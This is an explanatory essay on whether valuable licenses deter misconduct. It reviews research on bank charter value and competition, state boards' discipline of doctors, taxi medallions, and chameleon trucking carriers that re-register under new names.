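The model covers a single round of lending, so a bank in it has no future profits to lose. It therefore shows that competition has a benefit that Keeley's account omits, but not that this benefit outweighs the loss of charter value. The benefit also depends on the interest rate affecting how the borrower behaves afterward and whether the bank is repaid, so it would not extend to a business such as taxis, where a high fare does not make passengers more dangerous.

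### Why thin margins can cancel the benefit

*Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping 2014) describes two replies to this argument, both from 2010. Wagner showed that the benefit may reverse when banks, as well as borrowers, influence how risky the loans are. Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out that a high loan rate causes more borrowers to default but also brings in more interest from those who pay, which the bank can use to cover its losses. Boyd and de Nicoló had missed this effect because in their model a bank's loans all succeed or all fail together.

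The table uses invented figures for a bank that lends $100 in many small loans, owes its depositors $104 and recovers nothing from a borrower who defaults.

| Loan rate | Share of defaults the bank can survive | Share of defaults it expects | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.6% | 9.0% | 0.6 points |
| 8% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.7 points |
| 6% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.4 points |

When competition lowers the loan rate from 15 to 8 percent, defaults fall by more than the bank's ability to absorb them, so the bank becomes safer. When the rate drops again to 6 percent, borrowers are already fairly safe, so the lost interest matters more and the bank becomes riskier. The risk of failure therefore follows a U-shape as competition increases. On this account, new rivals might make a local monopoly safer but would endanger a bank that already had several competitors.

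### Careful banks that fail more often

Like Keeley's argument, Arping's model concerns competition for deposits, but it reaches a different conclusion about how banks behave. Arping starts from the puzzle that the standard theory predicts bankers will become reckless as their margins shrink, when they might be expected to become more cautious.

Arping assumes that a bank's revenue is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and mR, where R is a constant and m measures how carefully the bank monitors its loans. D is what the bank owes its depositors minus its safe assets. The bank fails if revenue is less than D, which happens with probability D/(mR). More careful monitoring reduces that probability at the rate D/(m²R), so it does less to prevent failure when D is smaller.

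Suppose R is $250, and m is 1 for a careful bank and 0.96 for a careless one, so the careless bank's revenue cannot exceed $240. A bank that owes $100 fails 40 percent of the time if it is careful and 41.7 percent if it is careless. If it owes $50, the figures are 20 and 20.8 percent. (Real banks fail far less often.) Carelessness adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of losing the charter when the debt is $100 but only 0.8 points when it is $50. A bank with cheap deposits has a more valuable charter, but it also has less need to be careful to keep it.

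Market power therefore encourages a bank to be careful by making its charter more valuable and by reducing the temptation to take risks at the insurer's expense, since the bank owes less. But it also makes failure less likely, which gives the bank less reason to be careful. Arping proves that this last effect outweighs the other two when the bank owes little relative to its assets. Such a bank responds to new competition by lending more carefully, while a weakly capitalized bank may respond by taking more risk.

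Competition still makes every bank in the model more likely to fail, because the lost margin always outweighs any extra care the bank takes. It can also change how much capital banks hold. A highly profitable bank holds as much as it can to protect its charter, and a bank with thin profits holds the legal minimum. Arping cites a study by Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2009) that fits this pattern. It found that banks with market power may have riskier loans but tend to be less fragile, partly because they hold more capital.

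A regulator who sees loan quality improve after deregulation may therefore wrongly infer that banks have become safer. Research on the subject has the same problem, because some studies measure loan quality and others measure the chance of failure, and competition can improve one while worsening the other.

### Banks in concentrated markets

Boyd and colleagues tested their theory on about 2,500 small American banks in rural counties in June 2003. They kept only banks that operated in a single county, which let them match each bank to its local rivals. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the banks' percentage shares of local deposits, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal banks score 2,500. The average county scored about 2,850, and 32 counties were monopolies.

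Their measure of safety, the Z-score, adds a bank's average return on assets to its capital ratio and divides the total by the standard deviation of the return. A bank that earns 1 percent, holds 10 percent capital and has a standard deviation of 0.3 percent scores about 37, close to the sample average. Its return would have to fall about 37 standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

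Banks in more concentrated counties had lower Z-scores, which means they were closer to failure. Their profits were higher but also varied more, and the variation outweighed the extra profit. They also lent out a smaller share of their assets. A second sample of about 2,700 banks in 134 countries from 1993 to 2004, excluding the major developed economies, gave similar results.

This is evidence against Keeley's argument, but concentration is an unreliable measure of competition. A market with two banks can be very competitive if others can enter at any time. Jayaratne and Strahan found in a 1998 study that concentration rose when American states removed barriers to entry, because efficient banks could expand. A newly competitive market may therefore be misclassified as less competitive in studies based on concentration. Concentration may also result from past risk-taking, if reckless banks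 failed and left fewer rivals. Boyd and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it.

### American states open their borders

A change in the law gives a cleaner test of competition's effect than differences in market structure do. As states dropped their barriers to one another's banks in the 1980s and early 1990s, they exposed banks to potential new competitors. Jayaratne and Strahan found that banks had fewer bad loans after deregulation, which suggests that more competition went with less risk.

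Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, objected that a state's decision to open to outside banks might coincide with other changes there. If legislators tended to open when the local economy was recovering, loans would have improved anyway. They therefore compared holding companies in the same state and year, using distance to estimate how much new competition each faced, because banks are more likely to expand into places near their headquarters. For example, when California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California faced more new competition than banks in the north.

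For each subsidiary of a holding company, they listed the states whose banks could enter that year and gave nearby states more weight, so that a state 200 miles away counted five times as much as one 1,000 miles away. They then averaged the results across the company's subsidiaries, weighted by size. The sample covered 446 holding companies from 1987 to 1995.

The study's main measure of risk was the volatility of a company's share price. Another was the company's average loss on its worst 5 percent of trading days. Both rose by about 50 percent when a company moved from the 25th percentile of exposure to competition to the 75th, and seven other measures also showed higher risk. Because the effect is so large and comes from comparing banks under the same state government in the same year, it is the strongest evidence since the Texas findings that competition made American banks riskier.

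A volatile share price alone does not show that managers chose to gamble. When margins shrink, an ordinary loan loss takes a larger share of profits, so the shares become more volatile even if lending stays the same. That would be fragility in Arping's sense. Jiang and colleagues' other results suggest that behavior also changed. Banks with more exposure to competition had lower profits and charter values, earned more of their income from sources other than interest, and lent more often to new customers, about whom they knew less.

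Opening a border also lets local banks expand into another state, and the studies discussed so far had not separated this from the threat of entry. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, separated the two by counting, for each state and year, how many states' banks could enter and how many states its own banks could enter. Most of the laws, like Maine's, were reciprocal. They took effect only when another state passed a matching law, which raised both counts together. New York passed such a law in 1982, but by 1987 only five jurisdictions had matched it. The counts changed separately when a state opened its market without asking for the same in return. Colorado did this in 1991, admitting banks from the whole country when its own banks could enter only five other states.

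For each additional state whose banks could enter, profitability fell by about 1 percent of its level, the volatility of the return on equity rose by 2.2 percent, and the volatility of the return on assets rose by 1.4 percent. Local banks paid more for deposits, which reduced their margins. They lent less relative to their assets and relied more on fees. The main results also held when Bisetti and colleagues looked only at changes that came from the 1994 federal act, which no single state controlled. The results were weaker for holding companies than for individual banks.

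One of these estimates cannot hold across the whole range. A bank became 11 percentage points more likely to be a takeover target for each additional state whose banks could enter its home state, net of the number of states that local banks could enter. Colorado's 1991 law opened the state to banks from more than 40 others, so the estimate would imply a probability far above 100 percent. The direction of the effects is more credible than their size.

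Bisetti and colleagues suggest why their findings conflict with Jayaratne and Strahan's. The older method treats a state as deregulated from the year of its first interstate law, so it dates Colorado's deregulation to 1988, when the state signed a limited agreement with its neighbors. Loans may have improved after such laws because banks gained opportunities elsewhere, rather than because they faced more competition at home. A bank with new markets to enter can spread its risks, and its charter may become more valuable. This explanation is plausible, though the older measure's link to margins was not statistically significant in Bisetti and colleagues' data.

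### Small towns in the nineteenth century

Federal deposit insurance did not exist before 1933, so an earlier period can show whether competition increases risk without it. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied the National Banking Era of the late nineteenth century, when opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people required twice as much capital as in a smaller town. Towns with 5,900 and 6,100 people presumably differ little in other ways, so comparing their banks isolates the effect of a barrier to entry.

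Carlson and colleagues found that where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy was more active, but banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. The result supports Keeley's view that competition makes banks riskier, and it suggests that the argument depends less on deposit insurance than it seemed to in the 1980s. Bank owners can still gain from risk when their creditors are uninsured, provided that the creditors cannot monitor them closely. Towns where entry was harder had more stable banks but less credit, a drawback of protection that the earlier models left out by assuming that only savers lose.

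Zigraiova and Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability on average, even after correcting for moderate publication bias. They also found that results depended on how a study measured competition and stability. An average near zero could arise because competition made some banks riskier and others safer, or because many studies used poor measures, so it does not refute the studies of interstate barriers. It does make it hard to claim a large effect that holds everywhere.

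### Whether banks with valuable charters take less risk

Most of these studies concern the first half of Keeley's argument, the effect of competition. The second half, that a bank with a valuable charter takes less risk, is the part that matters for licenses in general.

American data from 1986 to 1994 fit the theory well. Banks with high franchise value held more capital and had less risky portfolios, mainly because they spread their lending more widely. But De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, found the reverse in a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023. Higher franchise value, measured in the usual way, predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency.

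An earlier version of this work, *Bank Risk and Bank Rents* (DeNicolo and Zotova, 2022), covered more countries, using data on 1,136 publicly traded banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. It allowed the relation between Tobin's q and later risk to change at a threshold estimated from the data. The threshold was about 1, the point at which investors begin to value a bank above its book value. Above it, a higher q predicted a higher risk of insolvency. Under the theory, charter value should restrain banks in this range, so the result is hard to attribute to weak banks alone.

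Some of the trouble may lie in q, which, as Gan pointed out, also reflects the government's guarantee and so overstates the charter value of risky banks. De Nicolò estimated the guarantee separately from profits due to pricing power, and found that an increase in either raised franchise value. In addition, most of the legal barriers to interstate banking were gone by 1995, so a high q after that date is probably due less to protected markets than it was in Keeley's sample.

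Saunders and Wilson argued in 2001 that risky growth can also create charter value, since investors pay more for a bank that is expanding quickly into profitable lines. In that case, the charter value results from the risk-taking and does nothing to prevent it.

Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014), in *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks*, asked why many banks with exceptionally valuable franchises lost heavily on new financial instruments in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. They argued that a valuable franchise can make a bank less cautious because it lets the bank borrow more and so take risks on a larger scale. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bank can borrow to buy securities that bring in an extra 1 percent a year but have a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the bank. If its charter is worth $20, the expected loss is $0.40. Lenders will advance it only $30, so it would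 earn $0.30 and declines. If the charter is worth $40, the expected loss rises to $0.80, but lenders may now advance $100, so the bank would earn $1 and accepts.

In terms of the deterrence condition, Keeley's argument holds G, the gain from misconduct, fixed while L, the loss of the license, varies. If a valuable license also lets the holder do more, G rises with L, and a larger premium does not guarantee better behavior.

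### When a valuable charter restrains risk

De Nicolò does not dismiss the incentive that a valuable charter gives a bank's owners to be careful. Standard models of a bank confirm it, but they do not guarantee that the banks with the most valuable charters will be the safest. De Nicolò and Zotova estimated that in two such models the incentive would outweigh other influences on risk only if banks' protected profits were unrealistically high. This is a practical problem for any license meant to act as a hostage, since other influences may swamp the effect of a modest premium.

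A charter restrains risk most clearly when its value comes from profits that failure would end and a gamble would not increase, as with the local monopolies in Texas. When oil prices collapsed, those banks were still solvent but close enough to failure for caution to make a difference. A bank far from failure has less reason to be careful, as Arping's model shows, and a bank that is already insolvent may gamble for resurrection no matter how much its charter would be worth if it survived.

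Legal restrictions do not always make a charter more valuable. González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, compared 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks under stricter regulation had less valuable charters and more reason to take risks. Jiang and colleagues mention a study by Barth, Caprio and Levine (2004) in which countries with higher barriers to new banks were more likely to suffer banking crises. Comparisons between countries, however, have trouble separating the effect of a rule from the reasons a government adopted it. Licensing regimes often combine rules that keep rivals out, which can make a license worth more, with limits on what its holder may do, which can make it worth less.

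A limit on borrowing can address the problem that Martynova and colleagues describe, since it stops a bank from using its franchise to expand its bets. Corbae and Levine (2019), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, found that competition makes banks more fragile but that regulators can offset this by tightening leverage limits, which also puts more of the owners' money at stake. Savers and borrowers would then keep the benefits of competition, which they lose when policy protects charters.

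Corbae and Levine also found that a limit on leverage does more good in a bank whose executives care about its long-run value. Their model separates the owners, who lose the charter if the bank fails, from the manager, who chooses the risk and may be less patient. Suppose a bank earns $1 a year and has a 98 percent chance of surviving each year. To owners who value a dollar next year at 95 cents today, the bank is worth about $14.50. To a manager who values next year's dollar at 85 cents, perhaps because of a bonus tied to this year's share price, it is worth about $6. The manager will accept gambles that the owners would refuse, and raising the charter's value affects the manager's choices less than half as much as it would affect the owners' choices.

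## Doctors and taxi drivers with a license to lose

When a bank fails, regulators can close it without proving that anyone misbehaved. A doctor keeps a license unless a state medical board finds misconduct and decides to revoke it, so the threat of losing it depends much more on the people who carry it out. Shirley Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, nevertheless argued that this threat was the best economic reason to license doctors instead of merely certifying them. By 2008 Svorny wanted states to stop licensing doctors.

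### What a doctor stands to lose

Svorny's argument starts from the premise that an exam can test medical graduates' knowledge but cannot identify those who will later defraud their patients. Patients often cannot tell good treatment from bad, even afterward, so doctors need some other reason to behave once they are in practice.

Doctors have reason to protect their licenses partly because states limit entry to the profession. States require years of approved schooling, supervised training and exams, which reduces the number of doctors and raises what they earn. The training is also a sunk cost, meaning that a doctor cannot recover it by leaving the profession. A doctor whose license is revoked loses both the extra earnings due to scarcity and the return on the training.

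Suppose a doctor earns $250,000 a year and could earn $100,000 in other work. Of the $150,000 difference, $90,000 repays the cost of training and $60,000 is profit from restricted entry. Losing the license costs the doctor the full $150,000 a year, because the money and years spent on training cannot be recovered. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth about $1.4 million to a doctor with thirty years left to work, and about $570,000 to one with five.

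Few doctors could pay a fine that large, and Svorny adds that people who expect a large judgment can move their assets out of reach or declare bankruptcy. Neither step would stop a medical board from ending a doctor's career by revoking the license.

Doctors do not have to be overpaid for the threat of losing a license to deter misconduct. Early studies found that medicine was unusually profitable, but in 1973 the economist Lindsay recalculated the returns, allowing for doctors' working hours and the risk of putting so much into one career, and found them no higher than normal. In the example, that would mean the whole $150,000 repays training, and the doctor would have just as much to lose. ProMarket's *Medical Licensing Drives Healthcare Prices* cites a 2008 study in which American primary care doctors earned 54 percent more than the average in five other rich countries, but American doctors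 who lose their licenses do not usually go on to practice abroad, so that gap does not measure what they would lose.

Training also gives a doctor a great deal to lose from the first day in practice, unlike the seniority pay that Akerlof and Katz studied. Svorny cites accountants in California, who had to work long hours at very low pay for two years to qualify, and then earned more than they could elsewhere.

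### Why a certificate is a weaker stake

A certificate tells customers who has met a standard but lets anyone sell the service. Economists have long preferred certificates to licenses because patients can still hire someone cheaper and less trained. Svorny accepts that a certificate can inform patients as well as a license can. Carl Shapiro and Leland had each shown how minimum standards or required training could raise the quality of care, but both acknowledged that certification would achieve the same result.

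Certification cannot preserve the premium, however, because competition from uncertified doctors would eliminate it. A doctor who loses a certificate can also keep practicing, so certification does not put the doctor's training at risk. If competition in the example left certified doctors earning $220,000 and uncertified ones $180,000, losing the certificate would cost a doctor $40,000 a year, compared with $150,000 for losing a license.

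Supporters of licensing have two older arguments against certification. Bad treatment of an infectious disease harms people other than the patient, and some patients may choose badly if the state lets them. Svorny notes that licensing can worsen both problems, because higher prices may lead people to treat themselves or turn to the black market.

### The cartel objection

Limits on entry also benefit doctors directly, and many economists think this is their real purpose. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) describes the usual coalition behind licensing as one of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that supported legal limits on alcohol, one for moral reasons and the other for profit. Reuben Kessel argued in 1958 that the American Medical Association (AMA) controlled the supply of doctors through its power to approve medical schools. He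 also accused the profession of banning advertising and enforcing a system of charging richer patients more. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that licensing had reduced the quantity and quality of medical care, and that governments should abolish it. In his 1971 theory of regulation, George Stigler explained why such arrangements last. Each member of a profession gains a lot from them, while each customer loses only a little and has less reason to organize. Politicians like them too, since customers pay through higher prices rather than taxes.

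Svorny replies that the premium pays for deterrence. On this view, some of the practices Kessel condemned may have been useful. A ban on advertising protects the premium from competition. Charging richer patients more raises doctors' incomes without necessarily turning anyone away, whereas a shortage of doctors raises their incomes by leaving some patients untreated.

The evidence on the profession's motives is divided. Svorny (1987), in *Physician Licensure*, reasoned that if strict licensing made doctors more trustworthy, patients in strict states would want more of their services despite the higher cost. Svorny found the reverse in data for the mid-1960s, which suggested that the interests of organized medicine had prevailed over those of patients. However, two studies from around 1980 found that medical school enrollment responded to demand from applicants and donors, which is hard to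 reconcile with the claim that the AMA fixed the numbers. Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, concluded that patients' lack of information explained the spread of licensing in the early twentieth century better than capture by the professions did.

A profession's motives matter less if the license deters misconduct anyway. It can do so only if boards are willing to revoke it, and the two accounts lead to different predictions about revocation. A cartel collects its premium whether or not anyone loses a license, so it has little reason to want revocations. If the premium is supposed to buy good conduct, patients are wasting their money unless boards sometimes revoke licenses.

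### How often boards take a license away

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards, describes the sanctions available to them in *About Physician Discipline*. Four of these sanctions matter most here, and Rebecca Allensworth, a legal scholar who studies licensing boards, has proposed choosing among them based on whether the doctor can practice safely. The table shows her rule alongside counts from the Pennsylvania Department of State for its State Board of Medicine.

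| Sanction | Effect | When it is suitable, according to Allensworth | Pennsylvania, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | A public warning | The doctor is competent and ethical now | 125 |
| Probation | Practice under monitoring or conditions | The doctor is safe only under those conditions | 87 |
| Suspension | No practice for a time | The doctor is unsafe now but could improve | 102 |
| Revocation | Loss of the license | The doctor is unlikely ever to be trustworthy | 17 |

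Another 108 people gave up their licenses voluntarily, which doctors often do to end an investigation. The board closed more than 18,000 cases in those five years. It granted 143 requests to reinstate a license and refused 11. The board oversees almost 56,000 Pennsylvania doctors, so a doctor's chance of having a license revoked in a given year was about 1 in 16,000.

Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* counts 1,196 serious actions nationwide in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. The total includes revocations, suspensions, surrenders and restrictions on practice, but not probation. From 2021 to 2023 the boards averaged 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors. Ohio's rate was 1.82 and neighboring Indiana's was 0.17. Doctors in Ohio are unlikely to behave eleven times worse than doctors in Indiana, so most of the gap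 probably reflects differences between the boards.

These totals are probably somewhat low. Oshel and Steinbrook used a federal database that boards must report to, and it showed no serious actions by Pennsylvania's board in 2023. The state's own figures for that year include 5 revocations, 17 suspensions and 11 surrenders. Some of those may involve other health workers the board licenses, but it is hard to believe that all do.

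Revocations would be rare if nearly every doctor behaved well, so their rarity does not prove that a license fails to deter. Complaints give only a rough idea of how much misconduct boards have to consider, because many have no merit. The Arizona Medical Board's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists 1,430 new complaints in the 2024 fiscal year, along with 37 reprimands, 33 probations and 12 losses of license. Boards' decisions after they have found serious misconduct are more useful evidence, because they come close to showing c, the chance of revocation after detection.

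### What happens to doctors who are caught

Allensworth helped code 264 disciplinary cases that the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners decided between 2016 and 2020. The board revoked the license in only 33 percent of sexual misconduct cases, and some of those revocations let the doctor reapply. Most revocations in the United States allow this, so they are closer to long suspensions than to the permanent loss that deterrence requires. The Tennessee board also let almost two-thirds of the doctors it found to have prescribed drugs improperly keep practicing, in a period when more than 10,000 people in the state died of overdoses.

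One of those doctors, while on probation after a criminal case for dealing prescription drugs, began selling forged prescriptions for cash and later pleaded guilty to two federal felonies. In 2019 a three-member panel reinstated the license with fewer restrictions than before. The member who led the discussion was on their second day in the job, had received two hours of orientation, and said the doctor had "a good heart". Nobody had told the panel about earlier disciplinary trouble in North Carolina, although the records were public.

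Boards usually ask whether the doctor can practice safely from now on, which helps explain such decisions. Allensworth asks the same question and thinks boards answer it too generously. Deterrence requires a harsher standard, because a threat that lapses whenever the offender seems to have reformed deters little. Once the harm is done, revoking the license of a doctor who has recovered from an addiction wastes years of training and may leave a town without a doctor. The board therefore has a reason to forgive, and doctors can foresee this before they misbehave.

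A larger stake can make the problem worse. Boards hesitate to revoke a license partly because of what the doctor would lose, so in the deterrence condition c may fall as L rises. If doubling L from $700,000 to $1.4 million also cuts c from 0.4 to 0.2, the expected loss from misconduct does not change, and patients pay the higher premium without any added deterrence.

A national study found that doctors who resumed practice after a moderate or severe board sanction were more than twenty times as likely to face discipline as doctors with a clean record. For lawyers the ratio is about thirty. The finding on doctors suggests that a first sanction short of revocation does little to restore the threat of losing a license. It doesn't measure how well that threat works on doctors in general, because the threat had already failed to deter the sanctioned group, and boards may watch those doctors more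 closely afterward.

Allensworth blames the leniency mainly on doctors judging other doctors. Nearly every American medical board has a majority of doctors, who serve part-time and for little or no pay. License fees provide most of the boards' funding, and members have an interest in keeping those fees low. A court can overturn a board's sanction but cannot make it more severe. Britain had a similar system until a series of scandals, including that of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered hundreds of patients. British cases now go to a separate tribunal, usually made up of a doctor, a lawyer and one other person who is not a doctor. The tribunal has to follow published guidance on sanctions.

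In 2019 and 2020, 88 percent of the 218 British cases ended with the doctor out of practice at least temporarily, compared with 56 percent in Tennessee. Case selection may explain part of the difference, because British officials settle minor cases with a warning or an agreement and send only serious ones to the tribunal. The evidence for the explanation based on self-regulation is also incomplete. The one study that compared American boards by their share of members from outside the profession did not establish that this share strongly affected how often they disciplined doctors, though almost none of the boards had an outside majority.

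### Why Svorny turned against medical licensing

Svorny had already limited the argument in 1997. Courts were holding hospitals and health plans liable for the doctors they used, which led them to watch doctors more closely. Svorny suggested that licensing might be worth keeping only for doctors who practiced alone or in small communities, where no institution supervised them.

Svorny (2008), in *Medical Licensing*, dropped even that exception and called on states to end the licensing of medical professionals, mainly because of the boards' record. Of the doctors with ten or more malpractice payments between 1990 and 2005, only a third had faced any board discipline. Boards depended on complaints from the public, which were a poor guide to serious problems, and proving negligence required expensive lawyers and expert witnesses. In one survey, 45 percent of doctors who knew of an impaired or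 incompetent colleague had not always reported it. These facts don't refute the theory of a valuable license, but they suggest that d and c were both too low for the license to do patients much good.

Svorny also argued that others now held a better hostage than the license. Most hospitals require doctors to have malpractice insurance, and an insurer, unlike a medical board, has to pay for the next mistake of a careless doctor it keeps covering. In a 1985 survey, doctor-owned insurers reported ending coverage for 0.66 percent of their policyholders in one year, roughly eight times the recent yearly rate of serious board actions. *Beyond Medical Licensure* (Svorny 2015) adds that risky doctors can pay up to five times the normal premium. Private certificates may also be worth more than the simple theory allows, because hospitals and health plans prefer doctors who have them. By 2008, about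 85 percent of American doctors held one from a specialty board.

Private gatekeepers have failed badly too. Three Dallas hospitals learned that the surgeon Christopher Duntsch was maiming patients, and each asked Duntsch to leave without stopping the surgeon from operating elsewhere. A hospital that removes a doctor quietly protects itself, and the next hospital bears the risk. Allensworth points out that doctors with bad records tend to end up in prisons or in solo practices that take cash, where patients have the least choice and no hospital is watching. These are the settings in which Svorny had once thought a license was still worth having. (Doctors can also try moving to another state, although the FSMB alerts other boards within 24 hours of a sanction if the doctor holds a license there.)

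### Separating deterrence from screening

A licensed doctor may be careful for fear of losing the license, or because medical school selected and trained careful people. Svorny's 1997 survey describes no study that separates these two explanations. Most of the research it covers is about how licensing affects earnings, the number of practitioners, their mobility and the quality of service. Results on quality are mixed. Carroll and Gaston, for example, found more accidental deaths from electric shock in places with fewer licensed electricians, perhaps because people there did their own repairs.

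The closest study, Guntermann and Smith (1988), looked at real estate agents. States that spent more on enforcement had fewer complaints, while education requirements for getting a license made no detectable difference. This supports the idea that discipline matters more than screening, but Svorny calls the data very weak. The study does not show whether agents behaved better because they feared losing a valuable license, since enforcement can also reduce complaints through fines and warnings.

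A better test would follow current license holders when something outside their control changes the value of their licenses. Their training and character would stay the same, so any change in conduct would be easier to attribute to how much they have to lose. Taxi medallions come close to providing this test.

### Taxi medallions

Many large American cities limited the number of taxis by requiring each one to have a medallion, a permit that its owner could sell. The price of a medallion reflected the profits buyers expected from restricted entry, so it worked like Becker and Stigler's entry fee for police recruits.

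Gallick and Sisk argued in 1987 that this stake benefited passengers. A city sets one schedule of fares so that passengers can estimate the price of a trip without bargaining or searching. But the schedule reflects average costs, and some trips cost the driver much more than others. Suppose two trips each take twenty minutes and pay $20. One ends downtown, where the next passenger is waiting. The other ends in a distant suburb, and the driver spends twenty minutes returning empty instead of earning another $20. The driver gains $20 by refusing the suburban passenger, although the law requires drivers to accept everyone.

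A large stake helps because refusals are hard to catch. If the driver owns a medallion worth $200,000, the threat of revocation outweighs the $20 gained by refusing as long as each refusal carries more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the medallion. If the medallion is worth $20,000, the chance has to be above 1 in 1,000. The city must also prevent an owner in trouble from selling the medallion before it is revoked, or revocation will cost the owner very little, as Williamson observed of restaurant franchises.

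Svorny thought the stake was most useful for taxis that carry travelers, who will probably never see the same driver again and whose bad experiences may hurt a city's tourist trade. Residents who use the same taxis repeatedly can take their business elsewhere, so they might gain little from the higher fares. The elderly may be an exception if they have trouble protecting themselves, though they would pay more for the protection.

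Companies such as Uber brought in large numbers of drivers without medallions during the 2010s, and the price of medallions fell sharply. If Gallick and Sisk were right, drivers who owned medallions should have become more willing to refuse passengers. But a driver who loses passengers to competitors also has less reason to turn one down. Complaint totals can mislead too, because they fall when taxis make fewer trips, and a passenger whom a taxi refuses may order another car by phone instead of complaining.

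Ownership also complicates the test, because many owners lease their taxis to other drivers. A driver who leases may lose the job after refusing a passenger, but has no medallion to lose. An owner who borrowed most of the purchase price may also have little left to protect. If the medallion was bought for $800,000 with a $600,000 loan and is now worth $300,000, the owner has no stake left to lose unless the lender can pursue the owner's other assets. The most informative comparison would therefore be between owners who drive their own taxis and drivers who lease, using the share of requests for unprofitable trips that each group refused before and after medallion prices fell.

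## Trucking companies and financial advisers that return after losing a license

A taxi owner who loses a medallion has to buy another at the market price. For years, an American trucking company that lost its federal registration could get a new one for a few hundred dollars by applying under another name. Regulators call such firms chameleon carriers. Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheating firm cannot return under a new name. When it can, as in trucking, the threat of losing a license deters cheating less.

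### How a trucking company comes back

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees trucks and buses that cross state lines. Every company that runs them needs a USDOT number, which the agency uses to track the company's inspections, crashes and fines. A company gets one by submitting its name, officers, address, phone numbers and tax number. A store chain that moves only its own goods can then start driving. A company that works for hire also needs operating authority, and applying for it cost $300 in 2012. About 66,000 new carriers applied in 2010, and 80 percent of all carriers ran six vehicles or fewer.

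When FMCSA finds serious violations, it can order a company off the road. The order applies to the company, but the owner still has the trucks, the drivers and the customers, and can register a new company, perhaps with a relative listed as its head. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found 20 bus companies that were probably old ones under new names. One in California had lost its right to operate over an unpaid fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. Its apparent successor did business in a retail store, with the old company's brochures and business cards still on the counter.

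Until August 2008, FMCSA had no process for catching returning companies, even those that applied under their old name, address and phone number. That month a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. The operator was a chameleon carrier that FMCSA had ordered off the road two months earlier. The agency then began checking every application from for-hire bus companies and, from April 2009, from household movers. These made up only 2 percent of applicants, and the rest, mostly freight companies, went unchecked.

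### How many there were and how often they crashed

GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) searched the registration data of all new carriers for applicants whose details matched those of an older company. It counted a match only if the older company had a motive to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating or a bankruptcy. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Most of the increase came from growth in the total number of applicants, since their share of all applicants rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 percent.

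A match does not prove that a company is a chameleon, because two unrelated firms can pick the same name, and an owner may set up a new company after a divorce. But older companies with a motive to hide were about twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one, and coincidence would not produce that difference.

Of the suspected chameleons that registered between 2005 and 2010, 18 percent later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 percent of other new carriers. The suspected chameleons' crashes killed 217 people and injured 3,561. The gap probably overstates how much worse the chameleons drove, because GAO's figures include applicants that never went into business and so could not crash, while returning owners usually already have trucks and customers. Even so, FMCSA ordered only 7 percent of the suspected chameleons off the road for safety violations,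 compared with 11 percent of the others.

Once a suspected chameleon was operating, FMCSA had to prove that it was the old company, and the test varied by state. In Texas, a new company was not liable for the old one's debts and penalties unless it had clearly accepted them. A case in New York was hard to win if the two companies had ever operated at the same time. Florida required the same people to be involved in both, so an owner could avoid the test by putting a spouse's name on the application. A 2010 ruling left it unclear whether state or federal law applied, and officials in FMCSA's southern office said cases that had taken three to six weeks now took six to twelve months. The fine for a first evasion was between $200 and $500, which could be less than the $300 application fee.

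### What revocation costs a company that can return

A license deters misconduct when the expected loss, d × c × L, exceeds the gain, where d is the chance of detection, c is the chance of revocation once caught, and L is the holder's loss. If the owner of a small trucking company earns $40,000 a year more than in the next best line of work, the registration is worth $400,000 at a discount rate of 10 percent. Skipping repairs saves $30,000 a year. If inspectors have a 0.3 chance of noticing each year and FMCSA then shuts down half of the companies they catch, the expected loss is 0.15 × $400,000, or $60,000. That is more than the savings, so the owner pays for the repairs.

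If the owner can return, L falls from the franchise value to the $300 cost of a new registration plus the income lost while waiting for it, say $5,000. The expected loss drops to about $800, so the owner skips the repairs, even though inspectors are as alert and FMCSA is as willing to act as before.

Most cases fall between these two. If the regulator blocks the return with probability q, the owner's loss is

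L = q × V + (1 − q) × k

where V is the franchise value and k is the cost of starting again.

| Chance that the regulator blocks the return | Owner's loss from revocation | Expected loss from a year of skipped repairs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,300 | $800 | Skip repairs |
| 10% | $45,000 | $6,700 | Skip repairs |
| 50% | $203,000 | $30,400 | Make repairs, barely |
| 100% | $400,000 | $60,000 | Make repairs |

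Making a license more valuable does little to deter misconduct if a holder who loses it can easily return. If the chance of being blocked is 10 percent, doubling the franchise value to $800,000 raises the expected loss only to about $12,700. The example also probably overstates the value of a trucking license, because a business that anyone can enter for $300 is unlikely to offer a premium close to $40,000 a year. Cheap entry makes the license both less valuable and easier to replace.

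Fines have the same limit. An owner who can abandon a company along with its debts will never pay a fine much larger than the cost of a new identity, as the California bus company's unpaid $5,000 suggests. FMCSA officials told GAO that they had to set fines high enough to hurt but not so high that carriers would become chameleons to avoid them.

### What the regulator changed

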